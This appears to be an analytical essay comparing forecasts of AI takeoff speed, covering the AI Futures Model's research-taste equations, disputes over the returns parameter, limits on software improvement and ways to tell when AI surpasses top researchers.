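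If software improves by 6 OOMs in the first year after full automation, as Greenblatt expects, a rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM adds 7.2 SDs, which gets the company to SIAR within that year. At a rate of 0.6, the same progress adds 3.6 SDs, and the AI ends the year about one gap above the best researcher. The AI Futures Project's model has an equivalent rate, the taste slope, which sets how quickly AI's research taste rises with effective compute.

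## Modelling progress between milestones through research taste

The taste slope is an input to the AI Futures Model. This model replaced the April 2025 forecast's separate estimates of the gaps between milestones with a continuous simulation of one company, starting from the present. The model's milestones are levels of ability that the company's AI reaches during the simulation, so changing one input can move all the later dates together.

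The AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages. In the first, AIs automate coding, and the stage ends with the automated coder (AC). In the second, their research taste catches up with the best human's, which makes them superhuman AI researchers (SARs). In the third, they keep improving until they approach the limits of intelligence. The equations are the same throughout, and only the main source of progress changes.

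The forecasters repeat the simulation many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges they find plausible.

The April forecast gave a 30% chance that the first superhuman coder would lack something only a scientific breakthrough could supply. The newer model drops this feature and has taste rise smoothly with effective compute. Its closest equivalent to a company being stuck for years on one missing ability is a simulation in which taste rises slowly.

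### The loop from effective compute to better software

Effective compute, $E$, is the compute used for training multiplied by software efficiency:

$$E = C_{\text{train}} \times S$$

It determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve as $E$ grows by orders of magnitude (OOMs), and AI also becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do. The model assigns human coders and AIs to tasks in the most productive way, then combines the labour on each task, $G_i$, into a total:

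$$L = \left(\int_0^1 G_i^{-2}\,di\right)^{-1/2}$$

The exponent of −2 means a lot of work on one task can't make up for too little on another. If AI does half of the tasks at almost no cost and all the human coders move to the other half, total coding labour rises only 2.8-fold. If AI does 90% of the tasks, it rises 32-fold, because ten times as many people can work on each remaining task.

Extra labour in parallel is less useful than faster labour, so the model takes roughly the square root of $L$. The gains in the example shrink to 1.7-fold and 5.6-fold. The model then combines coding with the compute available for experiments, $C_{\text{exp}}$, to get experiment throughput:

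$$X = \left[\alpha\left(C_{\text{exp}}^{0.65}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\left(L^{0.5}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Davidson uses this kind of production function, in which $\alpha$ sets the importance of compute relative to coding. The median value of $\rho$ is −0.155, within the range Davidson considers likely. Because $\rho$ is negative, even unlimited coding labour can raise throughput only by a limited factor. Lifland remembered this factor as about 15, but the forecasters' 90% range runs from 2 to about 200. The exponent of 0.65 gives compute diminishing returns, so ten times the compute counts as only 4.5 times as much.

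Throughput measures how much experimental work the company gets through, and taste, $T$, measures how valuable that work is. Multiplying them gives research effort, which raises software efficiency:

$$R = T \times X \qquad\qquad \frac{\dot S}{S} = S^{-\beta}R$$

The second equation has the same form as the one in *GATE*. The larger $\beta$ is, the faster ideas get harder to find as software improves. Better software raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste, and the loop repeats.

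$T$ is the average taste of everyone choosing experiments at the company, including AIs. AIs replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, so the average rises slowly at first. With the December 2025 inputs, an AI as good as the median researcher would replace the weaker half of the staff but raise $T$ by only about 12%. An AI as good as the best researcher would raise it about 3.4-fold. In the model, AI taste could therefore improve steadily for years but bring little benefit until shortly before SAR.

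The simple average probably understates the influence of the best people, who can set the direction for everyone else. The model also cannot represent a person and an AI choosing better experiments together than either would alone. Both effects would make human researchers more valuable just before full automation than the model implies, and the second could also delay the point when a company gains nothing from keeping them.

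The simulated company splits its compute among training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions. A real company would probably move chips to whatever was scarcest, so this assumption likely slows the simulated one a little.

Separating coding from taste is also a modelling choice. METR's simpler model treats them as one skill, so Kwa sees it as a model of when AI research becomes automated. A model of what happens after coding is automated needs to measure an ability that still matters at that point. The AI Futures Model uses taste, although one could argue that coding and taste are the same ability applied to smaller and larger tasks.

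### Where the milestones lie

To predict when the automated coder will arrive, the forecasters need to know how much effective compute it requires. In December 2025 they estimated this by extrapolating the trend in METR's measurements of time horizon and guessing how long a horizon an automated coder would need. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human.

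In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and one on coding uplift. The uplift version fits the coding automation curve to current uplift and its growth rate, then uses the curve to find the point where AIs can replace all the human coders. The forecasters give this version the most weight.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is only mild support for that date, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

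The AI research milestones lie on a scale of research taste. With the December 2025 inputs, the median researcher is at 1, SAR is at 3.7 (3.1 standard deviations, or SDs, above the median) and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is at 3.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 50 (9.3 SDs above the median). Both milestones also require AI to do all the coding, so if AI acquires enough taste for a milestone first, it reaches that milestone only when it can do all the coding.

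The model also requires an estimate of how much taste an AI has when it first becomes an automated coder. If its taste is already close to that of the best researchers, the second stage is short. Kokotajlo checked the estimate by looking at the point in the simulation where coding goes about ten times faster, which was May 2030 with Kokotajlo's December inputs. AIs then had the taste of a median researcher, which Kokotajlo thought "sounds about right". This check can catch obvious mistakes, but it compares one intuition with another.

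### The taste slope

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives the slope as the number of SDs that AI's research taste gains per year of progress at the 2025 pace. A "year" here is an amount of progress in effective compute. If AI later improves ten times as fast, the company makes a year of 2025-pace progress in about five weeks, and taste rises by the full slope in that time.

With a slope of $s$, an AI that starts $z_0$ SDs above the median and makes $y$ years of such progress has a taste of

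$$T_{\text{AI}} = k^{\,(z_0 + s y)/3.1}$$

where $k$ is the ratio of the top researcher's taste to the median researcher's. Taste therefore grows exponentially with years of progress, although the full model includes an upper limit that gradually slows it down.

The forecasters estimated the slope from how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various measures. Lifland's median estimate was 2.1, which means an AI would go from the median researcher's level to about the 98th percentile in one year at the 2025 pace. The table shows how much the later estimates differ.

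| Forecaster | Slope (SDs per year of 2025-pace progress) | Top-to-median ratio | Time for taste to double at the 2025 pace | Progress needed from SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 9.4 months | 3.0 years |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 8.1 months | 2.7 years |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 6.5 months | 2.3 years |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 6.2 months | 2.1 years |

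The last column does not depend on the ratio, because SAR and SIAR are 6.2 SDs apart whatever the value of an SD. The ratio affects how much that distance speeds up research.

Estimating the slope this way has the same weakness as Greenblatt's comparisons, which come mostly from exams and games. The rate within the human range may also change above that range, where the model depends on it most.

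*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests research taste directly by giving AI models eight open-ended research tasks typical of work at leading AI companies. Each model designs experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so a model cannot score well just by writing better code. A model that matches an expert's score with half as much compute for consecutive experiments counts as having twice the expert's taste. This measure is close to $T$ in the AI Futures Model, where taste multiplies the value of experiments.

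Sherburn compared 20 models with the best expert attempt at each task. The strongest, Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the experts' taste, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, the taste of leading models doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. With Lifland's December ratio, the earlier rate corresponds to a slope of 1.4 and the later rate to a slope of 6.6. All the forecasters' values lie between these two slopes.

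The figure of 6.6 is too high because AI progress in 2026 was faster than the 2025 pace that defines the unit. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate by November. If that had been true of all leading companies for the whole period, the slope would be about 3.3, only slightly above Kokotajlo's estimate. The true slope is probably between 3.3 and 6.6.

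The sudden acceleration is also open to doubt, because progress showed no break in the trend when Sherburn measured the models' final scores instead of the compute they saved. By that measure, progress doubled every 14.6 months. The two measures may differ because experts' scores rise very slowly towards the end of a task, so a slightly better final score could save a lot of compute.

TasteVal also gives every model a fixed problem and a score to improve, so it doesn't test how well models choose which problems are worth solving. This part of taste may improve more slowly. In ronbodkin's takeoff model, taste has two components. One is skill at finding small experiments whose gains carry over to large training runs, which a company can check by doing the large run. The other is skill at choosing measures of success that correspond to real value, where companies may not discover a mistake until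 people use the AI for real work.

ronbodkin assumes that the first skill improves by 3 SDs per year of 2025-pace progress and the second by only 0.5. The model then predicts top-expert-dominating AI in February 2029. If both improve by 3, the date is June 2027. The 0.5 is an assumption, but the idea behind it has some support. AIs beat Sherburn's experts on tasks with a score, while Baig and colleagues found them worse than experienced researchers at judging which safety proposals were better. An average of the two skills would hide the slower one, even though it could hold up the whole project.

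### When taste alone is enough for acceleration

Once AIs do all the research, progress could speed up without more compute or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Whether it happens depends on $\beta$, which sets how fast ideas get harder to find, and $m$, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The taste slope and the top-to-median ratio determine $m$.

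With training compute fixed, effective compute grows only through better software, so taste is proportional to $S^m$. With throughput fixed as well, the equation for software progress becomes

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} \propto S^{\,m-\beta}$$

If $m$ is greater than $\beta$, software improves faster and faster. If $m$ is smaller, each improvement makes the AIs better researchers, but not by enough to make up for the problems getting harder.

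In the median case from December 2025, $\beta$ was 0.315 and $m$ was 0.248. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency raises the AIs' taste by 19%, but the next doubling requires 24% more research effort, so it takes about 5% longer than the one before.

The forecasters usually express this in terms of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research. With throughput fixed, uplift doubles whenever taste doubles, and taste doubles when software efficiency grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/*m*</sup>. Over that interval, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2<sup>(*m*−*β*)/*m*</sup>. The time needed for the next doubling changes by the inverse, so the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is

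$$b = 2^{\,\beta/m - 1}$$

The median values give 1.2, so each doubling of uplift takes 20% longer than the last. The fraction $m/\beta$ has the same role as the returns parameter $r$ in the April forecast, and must again be above 1 for acceleration.

The table shows how $b$ affects the step from SAR to SIAR, which takes about 3.8 doublings of taste at a top-to-median ratio of 3.7. The starting time of six months is only illustrative.

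| $m/\beta$ | $b$ | Length of the first four doublings (months) | SAR to SIAR through taste alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.7 | 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1 | 15 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 23 months |
| 0.79 | 1.2 | 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4 | 30 months |

Going from clear acceleration to slight deceleration only doubles the time to SIAR, but the effect is much larger for more distant milestones. Eight doublings take 19 months when $b$ is 0.7 but more than eight years when it is 1.2. So whether a taste-only singularity occurs matters less for when AI reaches the first milestone above the best humans than for how far it gets after that.

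The equation can't give a $b$ below 0.5, however quickly taste improves. The AI Futures Project lists this as a limitation but points out that the equation still allows extremely fast takeoffs. If every doubling took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would take only twice as long as the first. In the full model, the limits of intelligence prevent this.

The median case is so close to the threshold that modest changes in the inputs can change whether doublings speed up. They sped up in 38% of Lifland's simulations. If everything else stays at its December median, Lifland's August values for the slope and the ratio lower $b$ from 1.2 to about 1.07, and Kokotajlo's lower it to about 0.9.

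With Lifland's December ratio, an $m$ of 0.248 corresponds to about 1.35 SDs per OOM of effective compute, close to Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2, and puts SIAR about 4.6 OOMs above SAR. The two estimates aren't independent, since both rely on how quickly AI has passed through the human range. But their agreement suggests that the forecasters' differences over takeoff are more about how fast effective compute will grow than about how fast skill rises with it.

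### How likely a fast takeoff is

A takeoff can be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the company in the simulation keeps getting more chips. Suppose its compute for training and experiments grows tenfold after AIs have taken over all the coding. At the median $m$, the extra training compute multiplies taste by about 1.8, and the extra experiment compute multiplies throughput by up to 4.5. Together they raise research effort up to about eightfold, which can outweigh a considerable increase in how hard new ideas are to find.

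The table gives the December 2025 forecast for the time from automated coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It shows the model's result with Lifland's inputs, and that result after Lifland adjusted it for what the model leaves out.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |
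| Median | About 5 years | About 2 years |

Of the simulations, 38% had a taste-only singularity and 43% reached ASI within three years, so at least 5% reached ASI within three years without a taste-only singularity. At least 12% had one but took more than a year to reach ASI.

Lifland makes the adjustment mainly because the model ignores AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland also expects companies with abundant AI labour to shift towards research that needs less compute. Unknown mistakes in the model would probably make takeoff slower on balance, but Lifland thinks the reasons to expect a faster takeoff are stronger.

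Most of the adjustment goes to takeoffs of one to three years. This makes sense because chip factories have recently taken around two years to build, so better hardware could do little in the first year but might restart a takeoff that had stalled by the second. Still, the adjustment cuts the median by more than half, and Lifland made it by judgment. The two-year median therefore depends as much on Lifland's intuition about hardware as on the model.

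Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment, to a median of about 1.5 years, but trusts the model less on takeoff than on when coding will be automated. In the model, an early automated coder tends to go with a fast takeoff, partly because the forecasters assume that taste will improve quickly if coding ability does. But Kokotajlo suspects that a late start could also lead to a very fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated far more compute by then. The first methods to reach human level would probably use that compute inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement.

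In August 2026 Halstead dealt with hardware by putting a random cap on the time from AC to top-expert-dominating AI. The cap is two years, five years, ten years or no limit, each with equal probability. This makes the assumption easy to see and change, though the four values rest on intuition just as much as Lifland's adjustment does.

### Waiting for new models to train

In the December model, when the simulated researchers found a better algorithm, effective compute rose immediately, and so did the research taste of the AIs doing the research. In reality, existing AIs keep the same taste until the company finishes a training run that uses the discovery. This flaw mattered most in the model's fastest takeoffs.

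*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* corrects this by adding a simulated training run, which made takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs.

In the equations, the delay keeps $T$ constant between one model and the next, so research effort stops rising unless compute or coding improves. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so software progress slows until the new model is ready. The company still makes discoveries, but they can't yet help it make further ones. The runaway growth of a taste-only singularity depends on that feedback being immediate.

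If a training run takes three months, a five-year takeoff has time for 20 of them, and waiting for each one changes little. A six-month takeoff has time for only two, so the company would need an enormous improvement from each run to reach ASI. In the December model, it could make the same progress in many tiny steps.

A company could train for less time, but on the same chips a run half as long uses half as much compute. Losing those 0.3 OOMs, at 1.35 SDs per OOM, lowers the new model's taste by about 0.4 SDs. A run a tenth as long loses one OOM, or 1.35 SDs. If software is improving by several OOMs a year, it can make up for these losses, so the delay limits the fastest takeoffs but doesn't rule them out. Updating an existing model, as the company does in the *AI 2027* story, would also save time, though some discoveries, such as a new architecture, may require starting again.

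The forecasters originally made the change while working on Plan A, their proposal for managing the development of advanced AI. The change lets them estimate how much a policy that restricts compute would slow the leading company. But it also corrected an omission that had been in the published model for more than seven months, and the AI Futures Project warns that there may be similar delays nobody has thought of yet. Any such delay would also add little to a takeoff of several years but a lot to one of several months.

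## How much the forecasts depend on the gap estimates

The April 2025 forecast is the easiest to test because most of it follows from one judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that humans would need $x$ more years to get from an AI as good as a company's median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). From that guess, they used a formula to calculate the distance to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and then to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

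### How an error in one guess grows

Their median for $x$ was 5 years, with an 80% range of 1 to 25. The table uses their progress multipliers and their median of 1.5 jumps from SIAR to ASI.

| $x$ | SAR to SIAR, research years | SAR to SIAR, calendar time | SIAR to ASI, research years | SIAR to ASI, calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 13 days | 4.4 | 3 days |
| 5 | 19 | 3.5 months | 80 | 7 weeks |
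| 10 | 60 | 11 months | 560 | 11 months |
| 25 | 394 | 6 years | 18,000 | 30 years |

A 25-fold range in $x$ becomes a 170-fold range in the first gap and a 4,000-fold range in the second. The multipliers shorten all the times but leave the ratios between them unchanged, so the calendar forecast is as uncertain as the research years.

The errors compound because each median-to-top gap multiplies the total research done so far by the same factor, $g$. If the total starts at 10 years of research, it grows to $10g$ years at SAR, $10g^3$ at SIAR and $10g^6$ at ASI. If the true value of $g$ is twice the forecasters' estimate, AI needs twice as much total research to reach SAR, 8 times as much for SIAR and 64 times as much for ASI.

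Uncertainty in $x$ makes the published median of about four months from SAR to SIAR less informative than it looks. If $x$ follows the forecasters' distribution and everything else stays at its median, the step has about a 24% chance of taking less than a month and a 28% chance of taking more than a year.

The starting figure of 10 years is also a rough guess, but it matters less. When $x$ is 5, halving the starting figure to 5 years raises the SAR-to-SIAR gap from 19 research years to 30, and doubling it to 20 years lowers the gap to 14.

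### The dispute over returns to research

The forecasters' disagreement is easier to see in their estimates of the returns parameter, $r$, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived a value of about 4 from their guess for $x$, and they report that Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2. Davidson and Houlden estimated 1.2 in 2025, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett put it near or below 1 in a 2025 post for Epoch AI.

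To compare these values, suppose that 15 years of research have gone into AI by the time SAR arrives, that AI speeds up research 25-fold at that point, and that the multiplier then rises in step with AI's skill. The time in years for skill to improve tenfold, which is roughly the distance to SIAR, is

$$T = \frac{15}{25}\cdot\frac{1-10^{(1-r)/r}}{r-1}$$

(When $r$ is exactly 1, $T$ is 0.6 times the natural logarithm of 10.) The last column of the table shows how long a second tenfold improvement would take.

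| $r$ | Who holds it | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First tenfold improvement | Second tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | 0.59 | 2 months | 11 days |
| 2 | Davidson, 2022 | 0.71 | 5 months | 7 weeks |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden, median | 0.89 | 11 months | 8 months |
| 1 | Close to Erdil and Barnett | 1 | 17 months | 17 months |
| 0.79 | AI Futures Project, December 2025 median | 1.2 | 2.4 years | 4.4 years |
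| 0.4 | Davidson and Houlden, low end | 2.8 | 31 years | 970 years |

The time in the first row is shorter than the published four months because Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a bigger skill gap when they estimated the research needed than when they estimated the speedup.

For every value in the table except the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, AI reaches SIAR within two and a half years. With those same values, the second improvement comes anywhere from 11 days to more than four years later. So the dispute over $r$ is mostly about how far AI gets beyond the first milestone above the best humans.

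Erdil and Barnett argue that $r$ is low because AI research relies on experiments and data as well as thinking. Even if $r$ starts above 1, they expect it to drop below 1 soon after an intelligence explosion begins, so software efficiency would increase less than tenfold before acceleration ends. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that these factors matter but expect $r$ to stay well above 1.

Davidson and Houlden start from data and make a series of adjustments:

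| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data on training efficiency in computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training stage | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware to design algorithms for | × 0.56 | 1.7 |
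| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Halfway through, their estimate is 4, the same as Kokotajlo and Lifland's. Their final estimate is much lower because they make three downward adjustments for a world with fixed hardware and fewer easy discoveries.

The doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The final estimate would be about 1.0 with 1.7 and 1.5 with 2.5. The median is therefore either at the threshold for acceleration or comfortably above it, depending on which of two weak sources of evidence is used for this one adjustment.

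Kokotajlo and Lifland object to the same adjustment because they consider a factor of 2 too small. Efficiency data measure how much less compute 2025 algorithms need to match an AI from 2015. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also like to know how much more compute 2015 algorithms would need to match an AI from 2025. They suspect the second number is far larger, since old methods might never reach some new abilities.

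That is a good reason to think efficiency data understate $r$, but it doesn't show by how much, because the second number is very hard to measure. Their value of 4 comes from imagining how long humans would take to build an SAR, so it isn't separate evidence. I think Davidson and Houlden's estimate is better grounded, though computer vision is very different from automated AI research.

The *AI 2027* forecasters have since moved towards the lower estimate. If the other inputs to their December 2025 model stay the same, the values in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* imply an $r$ of about 0.9 for Lifland, 1.1 for Halstead and 1.2 for Kokotajlo. All three are close enough to 1 that small changes could put any of them on the other side of 1.

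### Counting software gains instead of milestones

Davidson and Houlden calculate how much software improves after ASARA, their milestone for automated AI research, instead of estimating the gaps between milestones. They hold compute fixed and express the result in years of AI progress at the recent pace. Because they attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute, six years of software progress at its usual pace counts as three years of overall progress.

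The simulation has four inputs. The first is how much automation initially speeds up software progress, which ranges from a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The second is the returns parameter $r$, which determines whether progress accelerates, and the third determines how strongly the pace responds. The fourth is the distance to the limits of software. In the model, $r$ falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

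If the initial speedup stayed constant all year, making three years of overall progress in that year would require a speedup of at least 6, and making ten years of progress would require at least 20. The table compares the chances under this assumption with the published results to show which inputs matter.

| Progress at the recent pace | Time taken | Published chance | Chance at a constant pace |
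|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results barely change, because simulations that speed up roughly offset those that slow down. These results depend mainly on the initial speedup. The four-month results depend heavily on acceleration, so the dispute over $r$ matters much more for them.

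The estimate of the initial speedup may be too low. Most of the methods Davidson and Houlden considered gave figures above 8, including 10 and 28 from interviews with researchers and 15 from a simple economic model. They chose 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AIs would already have made the easiest improvements. With a median of 15 and an equally wide range, the constant-pace version gives an 83% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 40% chance of ten.

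Two changes to the model's structure made little difference. The first accounted for the time it takes to train new models and assumed that the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs. It changed the published probabilities by no more than two percentage points. The second introduced the automated researchers gradually and did not change the main conclusion.

Davidson and Houlden had to convert milestones into years of progress to compare their forecast with *AI 2027*. They used Greenblatt's rough figures to place SIAR about six years of progress beyond their starting point, and they guessed that ASI was another four years beyond SIAR. On this basis, they give about a 20% chance that a software intelligence explosion would be faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. A forecast of software gains doesn't need the gap estimates unless it is used to predict what the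 resulting AI could do.

### How far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) after AI research is automated. The first 2 to 6 would bring AI training up to the efficiency of human learning. The other 4 to 10 would come from ways AI might learn more efficiently than people.

The largest factor concerns data. Language models learn best from about 20 pieces of text per adjustable parameter, but a human brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses and only about a billion seconds of experience by the age of 30. If the same rule applied to brains, longer training could make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Better teaching material might contribute a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. Four smaller factors come from more relevant material, the best human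 genes, better learning algorithms and easier coordination.

Multiplying all seven gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought they might be counting some gains twice, so they cut the upper figure to 10. That one correction is a factor of 10,000, as large as the entire improvement that Epoch AI allows by default in *GATE*. Davidson's 2023 model allows a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider Epoch AI's figure far too low.

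The limit also affects how long progress can accelerate. If $r$ falls linearly from $r_0$ to zero over $D$ OOMs, it reaches 1 after $D(1-1/r_0)$ OOMs.

| Room for improvement | Acceleration ends after, if $r$ starts at 1.2 | If $r$ starts at 2 | If $r$ starts at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs (Epoch AI's default) | 0.7 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
| 6 OOMs (Davidson and Houlden, low) | 1 OOM | 3 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
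| 12 OOMs (Davidson's 2023 default) | 2 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 9 OOMs |
| 16 OOMs (Davidson and Houlden, high) | 2.7 OOMs | 8 OOMs | 12 OOMs |

With Epoch AI's limit, acceleration ends after a roughly fivefold gain, so even Davidson and Houlden's median $r$ leads to Erdil and Barnett's conclusion. Someone could therefore accept that progress will accelerate at first and still expect a small intelligence explosion.

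If SIAR requires about 5 OOMs beyond SAR, as Greenblatt's rate implies, Epoch AI's 10,000-fold limit (4 OOMs) would also put SIAR out of reach of software progress alone. The shortfall would be more than 1 OOM, because the limit is measured from today and companies will have used some of it before they automate research. Davidson's limit leaves plenty of room for SIAR. Neither default limit rests on much evidence, so the limits are one of the weakest points in the forecasts.

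A very high plateau in the progress multiplier affects the forecasts much less. In the *AI 2027* story, the multiplier reaches a million by 2035, but Kokotajlo and Lifland say a plateau at 1,000 would hardly change the story. Their formula supports this, since a plateau at 1,000 instead of 2,000 would add about three days to the median time from SIAR to ASI. Only a much lower plateau, such as one caused by scarce compute, would cause a long delay.

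### Why the second AI Futures model is slower

In the April 2025 model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, compared with 1.2 times in the December model's median case. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to its new estimate of the taste slope.

The second model can still produce the April model's result. Doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% overall they speed up at least as sharply as in the April model. That 17% rises to 35% among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, so anyone who now expects automation in 2027 has reason to give a fast takeoff more weight than the overall results suggest.

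The time from automated coder to ASI is very sensitive to the taste slope. Several other inputs can also push it beyond six and a half years:

- the number of median-to-top gaps between SAR and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI)
- how fast software was improving in 2024
- the ratio between top and median researchers' taste
- how much research slows down with less compute for experiments
- how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research
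- how much taste the first automated coder has

The estimate of the gap between SAR and TED-AI is the clearest case of a judgment made without data. How much the gap affects the forecasts depends on whether progress is accelerating. The table assumes that only taste improves, the first doubling takes six months, and top researchers have 3.7 times the taste of median ones.

| Gaps above SAR | Each doubling takes 0.7 times as long | Each takes equally long | Each takes 1.2 times as long |
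|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 23 months | 30 months |
| 3 | 17 months | 34 months | 4.5 years |
| 4 | 19 months | 3.8 years | 7.4 years |

An error of three gaps shifts the forecast by nine months if progress accelerates sharply, but by more than six years if it slows down. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff therefore needs a more accurate estimate of the number of gaps than one who expects a fast takeoff.

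### Guesses that nobody can check yet

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. One of its methods added up several gaps between existing AI and a superhuman coder. titotal objected that the forecasters had guessed the size of these gaps, and that nobody could validate the guesses because they concern technology that doesn't exist yet. titotal also argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong theoretical or empirical support.

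The forecasters defended their approach in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, saying that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". People have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, such as whether to spend years at law school, so those who refuse to estimate a date often assume one without saying so.

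This is a good reason to make estimates, but it doesn't make them reliable. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic found moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in one version of the model. The chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The 27-month shift is more than twice the takeoff forecast's median time from superhuman coder to ASI.

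titotal had exposed one of the bugs by running the model backwards and comparing the results with the past. Fixing that bug alone moved the median by nine months. Nobody can run the same test on the gaps above human level, because no AI has crossed them, so similar mistakes in the takeoff forecast would be harder to find.

### Which conclusions depend least on the inputs

All three approaches give a substantial chance of a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. The chance is about 50% in the April forecast, by construction, 38% in the December model with Lifland's inputs, and about 20% in Davidson and Houlden's model. The last figure is probably too low for the real world because it assumes that companies get no more chips. The forecasters share surveys and have reviewed one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.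 But anyone who put the chance below 5% or above 90% would have to reject most of the forecasters' inputs.

The forecast that a SIAR would follow an SAR within a few years also holds for most proposed values of $r$. It depends more on how much AI speeds up research at SAR and on how much room software has to improve. If the speedup is 8-fold instead of 25-fold, the step from SAR to SIAR takes roughly three times as long at each value of $r$ compared. It then takes about six months if $r$ is 4, three years if $r$ is 1.2 and seven and a half years if $r$ is 0.79.

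The forecast date of ASI is much less reliable, because modest changes to $x$, $r$, the limit on software or the number of gaps shift it by years, and the forecasters have little evidence about any of them. Whether progress accelerates after full automation is just as uncertain, since the median estimates now fall on both sides of the threshold.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues relied on an estimate from METR, which guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the company were progressing at anything from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. The estimate is direct evidence that AI research is speeding up and a good reason to expect an SAR sooner. It is much weaker evidence about $r$ beyond the human range, because today's AIs still work alongside human researchers and companies are still adding chips.

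## How to tell when AI has passed the best human researchers

A company could double its pace of progress with AIs that are worse than its best researchers if it ran enough of them, so faster progress alone doesn't show which milestone AI has reached. The milestones depend on choices that companies never face in practice. Under the November wording of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone, a company would have to prefer its AIs alone to the world's best researchers without AI. Nobody can hire that team of researchers, and no company will dismiss its whole staff to test how well its AIs do alone.

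A company could run a small trial by handing a few randomly chosen AI research projects entirely to AIs. Any progress on them would establish what Cotra (2026) calls adequacy in *Six milestones for AI automation*. Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major industry has always cut its output to zero. Parity is harder to establish this way, because the AIs would still use tools and ideas from human colleagues on other projects. A short trial might also end before anyone noticed that a research direction was bad.

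The company could instead take AI away from some of its teams. That would exaggerate AI's contribution, because people who have stopped writing their own code would be slower than a team that had never had AI. For now, forecasters mostly rely on less direct evidence.

### Tasks with clear answers and tasks without

METR's time horizon is the length of task that AI completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

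It is hard to say what horizon an SAR would have. If the trend continued, models would reach a working month (167 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in October 2028. Even for the automated coder, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* leaves open what horizon is needed and whether any finite horizon would be enough.

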